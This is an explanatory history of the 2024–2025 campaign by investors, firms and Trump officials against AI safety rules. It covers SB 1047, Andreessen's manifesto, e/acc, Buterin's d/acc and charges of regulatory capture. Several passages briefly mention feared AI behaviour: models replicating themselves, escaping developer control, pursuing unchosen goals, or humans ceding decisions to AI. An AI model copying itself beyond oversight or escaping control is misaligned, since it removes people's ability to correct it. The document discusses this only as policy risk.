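# The Organized Political Backlash Against AI Safety, 2024–2025

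## AI safety in American politics before 2024

In 2024 and 2025, a loose alliance of American investors, technology companies, trade groups, think tanks and officials of the second Trump administration campaigned against safety rules for artificial intelligence and the people who proposed them. AI safety here means work and policy to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. Safety advocates are the organizations and people who campaign for binding rules on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The backlash followed the advocates' unusual success in 2023, when the heads of most leading AI companies, senators of both parties and the White House each endorsed some part of their case.

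### What the advocates feared and what they asked for

The public argument over AI safety began soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter warned of AI-generated propaganda, widespread automation of jobs and the loss of human control over society.

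Some of these worries were about what people might do with a capable model, such as designing a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Others were about the model itself, which might copy itself beyond its developer's control or pursue goals that nobody chose. The most extreme worry of this second kind was that such a system could cause human extinction.

The proposed remedies were of four kinds, which differ a good deal in how much they require of a company. A testing rule requires a developer to check a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. A reporting rule requires the developer to tell the government what it is training and what the tests found. Liability lets people sue the developer of a model that has harmed them. Licensing is the strictest, since it forbids building or releasing certain models without permission from an agency that can later withdraw it.

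### Altman before the Senate, May 2023

The most prominent request for licensing came from the industry. On May 16, 2023, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, together with Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and a well-known critic of current AI. John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked each of them for specific reforms. Altman's answer, in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), had three parts:

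- a new agency to license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability, with the power to take the license away;
- safety standards with specific tests that a model must pass before release, for example whether it can replicate itself and escape onto outside computers;
- audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, compared AI to nuclear power, where building a plant requires a license, and asked whether AI tools should require one too. Altman replied that OpenAI had been calling for this. Graham also asked whether the company claimed protection under Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Altman said it did not, and that companies should bear clear responsibility.

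When Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, doubted that any licensing scheme could cover so vast a technology, Altman answered that he wanted to license only much more powerful systems still to come. He told Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, that the easiest way to set the threshold was by the amount of computing that goes into a model. A better but harder way, he said, was to set it by what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He wanted lighter rules for startups, individual researchers and open-source projects, which publish their models for others to use and alter.

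Senators and witnesses at the same hearing raised several objections that opponents of safety rules later pressed. Kennedy had opened by hypothesizing that Congress might not understand AI and might regulate it anyway, in a way that harmed the technology. Altman warned that a clumsy agency could slow American companies until China overtook them, and that a regulatory burden OpenAI could handle might be too heavy for a smaller firm. Montgomery opposed a new agency and wanted to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The subcommittee's Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal, favored regulation but cautioned that companies would "run circles" around an agency that lacked money and scientific expertise.

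Marcus also warned of regulatory capture, in which a company or group shapes regulation to serve its own interest rather than the public's. In an example close to the one Marcus gave, a safety rule is so expensive to follow that only the largest companies can comply, which shuts out their smaller competitors. Altman's proposal was open to this suspicion because the head of the best-known AI company was asking the government to require a license to compete with it. Altman told Kennedy that he held no equity in OpenAI, which is relevant to his personal motive, but a chief executive can want the company to win without owning shares in it. The exemption for smaller developers is probably the better defense.

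### The extinction statement

Two weeks after the hearing, on May 30, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, also signed, as did executives from Microsoft and Google, but no leader of Meta did. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called for the kind of conversations that nuclear scientists were having before the atomic bomb was created.

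The sentence committed its signers to very little. It mentioned no law, agency or technical threshold, so a company head could sign it in May and fight a particular bill a year later without contradiction. Still, it made the risk of extinction respectable to raise in Washington, and politicians who did so could now cite the people building the technology. The center also cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future.

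### Biden's executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. Executive orders direct federal agencies and can bind private companies only under an existing statute. For the order's main safety provision, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense.

The executive order published in the Federal Register (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", which are roughly large general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security. Companies had to report their training activities, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine what it produces), and how they protected the training and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers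 deliberately try to draw harmful behavior out of a model. Until the government issued testing guidance, companies had to include any results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of AI to influence events, and self-replication.

The order left the Commerce Department to define which models were covered. Until it did, the order covered any model whose training used more than 10^26 operations, meaning individual steps of arithmetic summed over the whole training run. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of computing clusters also had to report them if the machines had fast enough connections and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven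 and a half days. Real training runs take longer because they fall well short of the maximum.

The reporting scheme was modest compared with Altman's three requests from May. It required companies to disclose their tests and directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, to write testing guidelines. It did not create a license, and companies that had filed their reports could release their models without government approval. Still, it was the first federal requirement that developers of the most powerful models disclose safety tests. It lasted less than fifteen months before President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

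### The firing and return of Sam Altman

Less than three weeks after Biden signed the order, a crisis at OpenAI gave critics of AI safety a story to tell about its supporters. Unusually, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's business and had a duty to humanity, not to investors. By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, the chairman Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

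On November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors fired Altman. OpenAI (2023) said that he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, offered Altman and Brockman jobs. By the following Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. Sutskever signed it too. In the letter, which appears in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, the employees alleged that the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission." Altman returned as chief executive within five days of his firing. Of the four directors who had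 voted to fire him, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

Many in the industry blamed the crisis at OpenAI on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good, for example by giving to the charity that saves more lives per dollar. Some effective altruists had concluded early on that preventing an AI catastrophe was among the best uses of money, and the movement became an important source of funds and staff for AI safety. Vinod Khosla, whose venture capital firm had invested in OpenAI, wrote in an op-ed in The Information, *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have delayed free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Effective Altruism Contributed To The Fiasco At OpenAI* likewise attributed the crisis to the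 board's concern with safety, and that concern to the movement's influence in Silicon Valley.

The charge had some basis. Toner and McCauley had both worked in the effective altruism movement, as Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* noted. The movement was already in disgrace because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, founded by its most famous donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, had collapsed a year earlier. Roberts (2023) discussed the two scandals together in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*. The remark about destroying the company, if a director really made it, sounded like proof that people in the movement would sacrifice a business worth tens of billions of dollars for an idea.

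Effective altruism is a weak explanation for the firing, though. The news site Semafor had counted three of the six directors as having deep ties to the movement, but Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* found good evidence for only two. D'Angelo's name had never appeared on the movement's main online forum, while Toner's had appeared 87 times and McCauley's 24. Two directors could not have removed Altman on their own. According to the same article, at least some of the staff revolt had a more ordinary cause, since the firing had derailed a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

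The participants' accounts also suggest that a dispute over safety did not cause Altman's firing. Emmett Shear (2023), whom the board brought in as interim chief executive, wrote within days that the directors had not acted over "any specific disagreement on safety". In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of witnesses and examined more than 30,000 documents. The firm found that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, and that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion and did not release the full review. But the people who fired Altman have given much the same account under oath. Testifying in 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Toner described a "pattern of behavior" related to Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight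 (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Sutskever confirmed writing a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman rejected the description.

Safety did play some part in the board's dispute with Altman. Toner said in May 2024 that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Her complaint was about his candor on safety, which is very different from a plot to halt AI. But most of these details came out months or years later. In November 2023 the directors gave no details, while Khosla's account was available immediately.

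### Events of 2024 and 2025

Congress had passed no general law on AI safety, so the contest moved to the states and then to elections. Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, stops states from regulating air fares. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited money to influence elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and others set up to back light regulation of AI.

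- **February 2024:** State senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models.
- **September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- **November 2024:** Donald Trump wins the presidential election.
- **January 20, 2025:** Trump rescinds Biden's AI order.
- **January 23, 2025:** Trump signs a replacement order, which appears in the Federal Register (2025) on January 31.
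- **May 8, 2025:** Altman asks the Senate for regulation that "does not slow us down", Fortune (2025) reports.
- **May 2025:** The House passes a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws.
- **July 2025:** The Senate strikes the moratorium from the bill.
- **August 2025:** Leading the Future launches.
- **September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, a California law on safety disclosure by frontier developers.
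- **October 2025:** David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture.
- **December 2025:** Trump signs an order against state AI laws, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
- **December 2025:** Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier models.

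## The accelerationist and techno-optimist case against safety rules

By the time Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, a loose group of engineers and investors called accelerationists had developed a general case against AI safety rules. They hold that AI development should go faster and that slowing it does harm. Their earliest argument starts from physics. A more influential one, by the investor Marc Andreessen, draws on economic history and takes a different view of what progress is for.

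### Effective accelerationism

In May 2022 a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement named to mock effective altruism. *Tech Strikes Back*, Nadia Asparouhova's sympathetic history in The New Atlantis, traces it to late-night audio chats on Twitter during the Covid pandemic. Many participants worked at large technology companies whose modest ambitions frustrated them. Jezos said he wanted an ideology "where the engineers and builders are heroes."

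Much of what followed was jokes and memes, but the founders also wrote down an argument. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which they posted in 2022, goes roughly like this:

1. Matter with a steady supply of energy tends to rearrange itself so as to capture more of that energy and dissipate it. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
2. Living things are one such arrangement. Two organisms use more energy than one, so life copies itself, and evolution follows.
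3. Intelligence is a faster kind of adaptation, since a creature that notices patterns can find new resources within its own lifetime.
4. Companies and states are larger organisms with people as their parts. In a market they compete for resources, which go to those that are useful to civilization. Capitalism is therefore a form of intelligence too.
5. Adaptation needs variety. By a theorem of the statistician Ronald Fisher, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members.
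6. A central authority cannot predict anything as complex as a civilization, and the information that reaches it is poor. It suppresses variety to make its task manageable, so a freer system eventually outperforms it.

The founders concluded that people should let the market find uses for a new technology, and that heavy regulation holds civilization back.

Fisher's theorem is the most useful part of this argument. Suppose that half of an industry, by size, consists of firms growing at 2 percent a year and the other half of firms growing at 10 percent. The average is 6 percent and the variance is 0.0016, so the average growth rate begins to climb by 0.16 percentage points a year as the faster firms make up more of the industry. If every firm grew at 6 percent, competition between them would not raise the average this way. A regulator who makes all firms behave alike therefore gives up this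 source of growth.

But the theorem concerns fitness for whatever the environment happens to reward, and it assumes that failures drop out without hurting anyone else. When a bad bakery closes, its customers can go to another one, but a laboratory that lost control of a dangerous system could cause a disaster that also struck its competitors and their customers. In that case, more variety means more chances of a disaster.

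### Whether a tendency in physics is a reason to act

The physics supports less than the founders claim. The theorem they cite, which goes back to the physicists Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks, compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards. The ratio of the two grows exponentially with the energy the process dissipates, so a process that dissipates more energy is less likely to reverse. This does not imply that the future that uses the most energy is the most likely one.

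Even if it did follow, nobody would be obliged to help. The founders wrote about following the "will of the universe", and a reader commenting on the *Notes* compared this to a doctor refusing to treat someone's mother for cancer because her body will return nutrients to the ecosystem. The comparison is crude but correct. If the tendency were irresistible, e/acc would not need followers, and if people can resist it, they need another reason not to.

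The founders also want growth because they value life and intelligence, and they think a civilization must keep adapting and eventually leave Earth to last. Anyone who shares that goal has reason to want growth, but the goal does not especially favor human beings. The founders professed no particular allegiance to biological life and expected intelligence to move to other materials. They compared people who fear this to a species that fears its own evolutionary offshoots. When others worried that such successors might be clever but feel nothing, the founders replied that conscious minds would outcompete unconscious ones, but gave no evidence. A reader could therefore accept every step of the argument and still end up with machines replacing people, the outcome that safety advocates most want to prevent.

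In practice the founders sounded milder than this. The New Atlantis reported that they repeatedly expressed support for work on aligning AI with human welfare. Bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder, called this work valuable "reliability engineering". The founders objected to letting fear determine how technology develops, and to people who wanted power over it. On that reading, e/acc accepts safety research and opposes only safety law.

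### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen helped create the Netscape browser in the 1990s and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, also known as a16z. In June 2023 he published an essay of almost 7,000 words attacking "doomers", a mostly hostile label for people who think advanced AI could cause catastrophe. Gordon (2023), *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*, covered the essay for Fortune. Andreessen stated his views more fully four months later in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). Techno-optimism is his name for the view that technology and markets are the main source of human progress. He put Beff Jezos first in his list of the movement's "patron saints", but he made little use of thermodynamics.

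Andreessen argues that growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He says populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, which leaves technology. Drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that markets guide technology better than planners do because the relevant knowledge is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that inventors keep only about 2 percent of the value they create. By that figure, blocking an invention costs the public about fifty times what it costs the inventor.

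Andreessen's best historical example is nuclear power, whose decline he blamed on the precautionary principle. In its strong form, the principle requires holding back a new technology until its makers have shown it to be safe. Coal plants kill far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear reactors do, so precaution about reactors probably did lead to many deaths. Andreessen applied the same reasoning to AI. He wrote that since AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics, the deaths that result from slowing it are "a form of murder".

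The manifesto is less persuasive about its opponents. Andreessen insisted that his enemies were ideas, not people, and then listed "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management" as names for one six-decade campaign against technology and life. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) judged that he would have had a powerful argument about the harm caused by delay if he had stopped before the list, and 404 Media accused him of attacking a strawman. The criticism is fair on AI safety, because several people who had signed the extinction statement in May 2023 ran leading AI companies and are hard to describe as opponents of technology.

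### Lives lost to delay

Some people who take AI risk seriously agree with Andreessen that delay is deadly, including Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) complained that the US drug regulator is far too slow to approve treatments, and gave the delays to Covid tests and malaria vaccines as further examples of excessive caution. Delaying a good treatment can kill people just as approving a bad one can, but deaths from delay get less attention.

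The sum changes if the technology itself might kill people. A delay of *t* years saves more lives than it costs if

Δp × N > D × t

where Δp is the reduction in the probability of human extinction, N is the number of people alive, and D is the number of deaths that AI would otherwise prevent each year. About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly 8 billion. Suppose, very generously, that AI would prevent all of those deaths. A one-year delay then costs 60 million lives, and it breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent a tenth of the deaths, 0.075 points is enough. These figures leave out everyone not yet born. In a 2022 survey that Buterin cited, machine-learning researchers on average put the chance that AI kills everyone at 5 to 10 percent.

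For his argument to succeed, Andreessen therefore has to count the victims of delay and also show either that the chance of catastrophe is tiny or that safety rules would do little to reduce it.

Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's firm, defended something like the view that the chance is tiny. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) recalled that many people had thought OpenAI's early model GPT-2 too dangerous to release. He wrote that models many times more powerful had since been in use for years with minimal effect on security threats. That record should make people more skeptical of alarms about the next model. But the main worry was always about systems far more capable than those of 2024, and the record is much weaker evidence about them.

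The doubt about whether rules would help is harder to answer. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, the United States may suffer the harms of delay and gain very little safety. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, added that safety rules normally exempt a government's own military, which he considered the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligent AI. If a rule does not lower the risk, Δp is zero and Andreessen is right about that rule. But he would have to argue this for each rule separately, and he does not attempt to in his manifesto.

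### Whether markets would protect people

Unlike e/acc, Andreessen promised that humans would stay in charge. He wrote that the "techno-capital machine" of technology and markets works for people, who will always be the masters of technology. One of his reasons was comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. Andreessen believed this guaranteed high employment no matter what machines can do.

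The principle guarantees only that people would still have something to sell, not that they could live on what they earned from it. If software does an accountant's work for a dollar an hour, few clients will pay a human accountant much more, and a dollar an hour may not cover food. Andreessen could answer that machines have raised wages for three hundred years, which is true, but for most of that time the machines needed people to run them.

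Competition may also reward those who give up control to AI. Buterin argued that under any competition, societies where humans defer to superintelligent machines will outperform those where humans insist on deciding. Companies would face the same pressure. A bank whose managers review every decision its AI makes will be slower than a rival that lets the AI decide, and customers will tend to prefer the faster bank. Even if each company's choice made business sense, people could end up with little say in how the economy runs.

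Buterin's other objection was that, although newer technology often fixes the problems of older technology, this doesn't happen by itself. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels became cheap after governments and companies deliberately paid for decades of research. Both cases fit a mixed view better than Andreessen's, since markets drove much of the progress after someone had chosen the direction.

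### Buterin's middle position

Buterin called his own view d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential. He wanted to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, provided they do not give control to a small elite. For example, better air filters and fast vaccine production would limit the harm from an artificial plague, and secure chips in phones protect against hackers. Another example is Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, which favors notes that users across the political spectrum approve. The approach is appealing because good defenses reduce the need for coercion, as when a city with clean indoor air has less reason to order a lockdown.

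He shared the accelerationists' fear of central power because AI may remove the old limit on how many people a dictator can watch, and so allow a regime to last forever. He was also scathing about the OpenAI board that had just fired Sam Altman, and saw it as an example of the danger of giving a few people opaque power and hoping they use it wisely.

The objection that troubled Buterin most came from AI safety researchers, who argued that defenses take decades to build and superintelligent AI might be only five or six years away, so the dangerous work must also be slowed. In *d/acc*, published in January 2025, he gave two answers. The first was legal liability, mainly for users of AI, because they decide what it does. Since users may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, he was willing to extend liability to the companies that build and deploy models, and perhaps to owners of equipment that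 an AI hacks.

If liability were not enough, Buterin would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed off every week. Each approval would cover all the chips or none, so no government could quietly exempt its army. He admitted that this would only buy time, because a laptop may be able to do in five years what takes a supercomputer now. It would still be much more drastic than the testing and liability rules in SB 1047. Buterin started out sympathetic to e/acc, and he went this far because he took seriously the possibility that superintelligence is close.

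### The Little Tech Agenda

Andreessen's firm turned its philosophy into a lobbying program. On July 5, 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) declared in *The Little Tech Agenda* that bad government policy had become the greatest threat to "Little Tech", their term for startups. They promised to support politicians who backed startups and oppose those who did not, regardless of party or other issues. They also accused large companies of regulatory capture.

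AI is a small part of the agenda. Andreessen and Horowitz also objected to the government's treatment of cryptocurrency companies, limits on large companies buying startups, and a proposed tax on unrealized capital gains (increases in the value of unsold assets). They asked for more nuclear power, more skilled immigration and more military contracts for new companies. Much of this would suit any venture capital firm, whatever its views on AI.

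The firm's slogan on AI was to regulate use, not development. Perault, its head of AI policy, explained the reasoning in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025). He argued that if someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not tell the manufacturer how to make hammers. Likewise, he wrote, Congress never regulated the protocols that carry internet traffic, but people who commit crimes online still face prosecution. Perault wanted prosecutors to enforce existing fraud, civil rights and competition laws against people who misuse AI, with more training and money if they need it. He argued that rules on building models burden startups that cannot afford dozens of lawyers, and do not make a fraudster any more liable.

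Casado argued that regulators should justify new rules by identifying marginal risk, by which he meant a kind of risk that existing computer systems do not pose and existing policy cannot handle. He thought internet worms had once met that standard but AI had not yet done so.

The slogan works well for a crime like fraud, where the harm is limited, the police can find a culprit, and the threat of prison deters others. But if a model helps someone release a pathogen, the prosecution comes after the epidemic, and if a model copies itself out of a laboratory during training, there is no user to prosecute. Perault's history is also selective. American regulators approve aircraft designs and medicines before anyone may sell them, because waiting for accidents would do too much harm. The real disagreement is over whether AI is more like a hammer or more like those products, and the hammer analogy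 assumes the former.

The firm's better argument is that lasting rules on AI development are hard to write. Casado, Perault and a colleague argued in a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* that such rules are hard to define, easy to evade and likely to become obsolete. Buterin had disagreed with the claim that SB 1047 threatened open-source AI, but he came to a similar view of its threshold. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and Buterin noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had since trained a model of leading quality for about $6 million. This is a stronger reason to let regulators update thresholds than to have no rules on development at all.

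### From online subculture to the White House

In December 2023 Forbes revealed, against his wishes, that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a former quantum computing engineer at Google. Verdon then became a public spokesman for a movement of pseudonymous accounts. Fortune (2023) reported that he defended billionaires on Lex Fridman's popular podcast that same month.

The movement was not yet aligned with a political party. An informal Twitter poll of e/acc supporters, described in The New Atlantis, split about evenly between left and right. Andreessen called techno-optimism a material philosophy, not a political one, but *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023) disputes this. According to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023), Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the Senate, still listened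 to Andreessen that October and was about to host him at a forum on AI. Accelerationists and safety advocates were also still talking to each other. Buterin thanked both Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, for comments on his essay.

On July 16, 2024, eleven days after publishing their agenda, Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump on their firm's podcast. *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (Hetzner, 2024) summarized their three main reasons as taxes, AI and cryptocurrency. For Andreessen, the "final straw" was the tax on unrealized gains, at 25 percent a year for people worth more than $100 million. He argued that startup founders would have to keep selling shares in their companies to pay it.

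Andreessen said that Biden's executive order on AI would create a cartel like OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. He also said Biden officials had told him they could classify areas of mathematics as state secrets if AI research went in a bad direction. If true, that would alarm almost any scientist. The order itself was much milder and created no license, so the comparison with a cartel was exaggerated.

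Personal grievance may also have mattered. Masnick (2026), in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, thought the most telling part of the podcast was the founders' complaint that Biden and the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission would not meet them. Masnick also doubted their concern for small companies, because Andreessen had sat on Meta's board for years. AI safety rules were only one of the founders' reasons for backing Trump, and the same seems true of the other technology investors who moved to him. Elon Musk, for example, endorsed Trump the same month, although he had signed the 2023 pause letter.

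After the election, several of these investors and their allies took government jobs. Trump made David Sacks, co-founder of the venture firm Craft Ventures, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and appointed Krishnan senior policy adviser for AI. Scott Kupor, Andreessen Horowitz's first employee and its managing partner, was to run the federal government's personnel office. Axios (2025) also listed Michael Kratsios of the AI company Scale AI and Emil Michael, formerly of Uber. Fortune (2025) described the result as "the Andreessen Horowitz White House in some ways".

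Krishnan became a main author of Trump's AI Action Plan, according to the Milken Institute's *Sriram Krishnan*. In June 2026 he announced that he was leaving to found an outside institution on AI policy, according to Constantin (2026), *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*. By the end of that month Andreessen had a seat on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon. His firm had billions of dollars at stake in decisions the board helps shape, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon’s board, and the old line blurs*.

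## The charge of regulatory capture and effective-altruist influence

When Andreessen and Horowitz accused large companies of regulatory capture in July 2024, critics of AI safety rules had already been making two charges for about a year. The first was that the largest laboratories welcome regulation because they can afford to comply and their smaller rivals cannot. The second was that a network of rich effective altruists had pushed fears of human extinction up Washington's agenda by paying for congressional aides, think-tank researchers and campaigners.

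Critics often combine the two charges because some of the same people appear in both, but they allege different motives. A laboratory that wants to shut out its rivals is seeking profit and has no reason to want AI to advance slowly, whereas a donor who fears extinction may want to slow every laboratory, including the largest. Proof of one charge is therefore weak evidence for the other.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

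In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how the two motives can work together, using the example of American states that banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited from them because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The two groups did not have to conspire or even meet. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers had money to spend on keeping it. Andreessen applied the model to AI in his June 2023 essay, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also cast AI safety advocates as the Baptists.

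The Baptists-and-bootleggers model explains why a rule might pass, but a rule can be good even if somebody profits from it. The model also fits AI awkwardly. Altman signed the extinction statement and asked the Senate for a licensing agency within the same month, so he would have to be both a Baptist, who supports a rule on moral grounds, and a bootlegger, who profits from it.

### Fixed costs and small developers

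The economic charge depends on compliance costs that do not grow with the size of the company. Suppose a rule requires safety tests, an outside audit and legal advice that together cost $2 million per new model. This adds 20 percent to the costs of a startup that spends $10 million on training, but only 0.2 percent to those of a large laboratory that spends $1 billion. If the rule drives out a startup that would have taken more than $2 million of the laboratory's profit, the laboratory is better off with the rule.

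If the rule covers only models that cost more than $100 million to train, as SB 1047 did, the startup pays nothing and the laboratory still pays its $2 million. A growing company would have to comply once it trained a model above that threshold, but compliance would then add at most 2 percent to the cost of training. That added cost is unwelcome but would rarely stop a company that had already raised $100 million.

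In Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), Mike Levine, a spokesman for the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued that rules aimed at frontier models would help startups that did not have to comply, because the costs would fall on companies that already had vast resources. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, took the opposite view of licensing, telling Politico that she thought only some companies could cope with it.

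They were talking about somewhat different rules, and both have a point. Licensing has drawbacks that the sum above doesn't include, since an agency may take months to decide and a company with friends there may get its answer sooner. The economic charge is much stronger against licensing than against a testing or reporting rule with a high threshold.

The laboratories' support for licensing is less clear than Altman's testimony suggests. In June 2023, a month after the hearing, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark tweeted that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". When legislators wrote binding bills, most of the large laboratories fought them. This is evidence against the idea that the bills were the laboratories' own project, but it does not entirely clear the laboratories of the charge, because a company that wanted protection from competitors would also oppose a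 bill that exempted those competitors.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng still maintained in *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025) that companies training large models had pushed governments to burden their competitors, including developers of open models.

### What researchers have found about capture

Most commentators on AI use "regulatory capture" to mean only that established companies use strict rules to keep out new ones, which the economist George Stigler described in 1971. Scholars use the term more broadly. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) defines it as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. This definition covers companies getting useful rules weakened as well as getting harmful ones passed.

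Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities, think tanks and other groups. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most of the experts worried that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed using regulation to affect competition, and two of those doubted it was happening. One thought AI companies did not yet have enough of a business to make this a goal, a view that was reasonable in early 2024 but no longer is. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars.

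A former congressional staffer described a subtler strategy, which fits the economic charge better. A large company can ask the government to require practices it already follows. This costs the company little, but its competitors have to spend money to catch up.

The experts named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence in 15 of the 17 interviews, and direct advocacy in 13. A company sets the agenda when, for example, it tells legislators that any regulation would make the United States lose the race with China. Most of the experts did not believe that industry had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues also questioned the sincerity of companies that accuse others of capture when it suits their interests, and cited Andreessen and his firm among their examples.

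The study used a small, non-random sample. It covered only corporate influence, so it can't show whether philanthropists had too much influence. Wei was a fellow at the RAND Corporation, a think tank central to the charge of effective-altruist influence, and gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the work.

Later research also found industry mostly resisting rules. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) listed 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 cases of them in 100 articles about the European Union's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The most common were narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation" and the avoidance of existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. The count is weaker evidence of capture than it looks, because a company that argues a rule stifles innovation may be right. It also offers little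 evidence about the United States.

In May 2026, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, by then Trump's former AI adviser, lobbied the president not to sign an executive order on AI. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that both men played a key role in the outcome.

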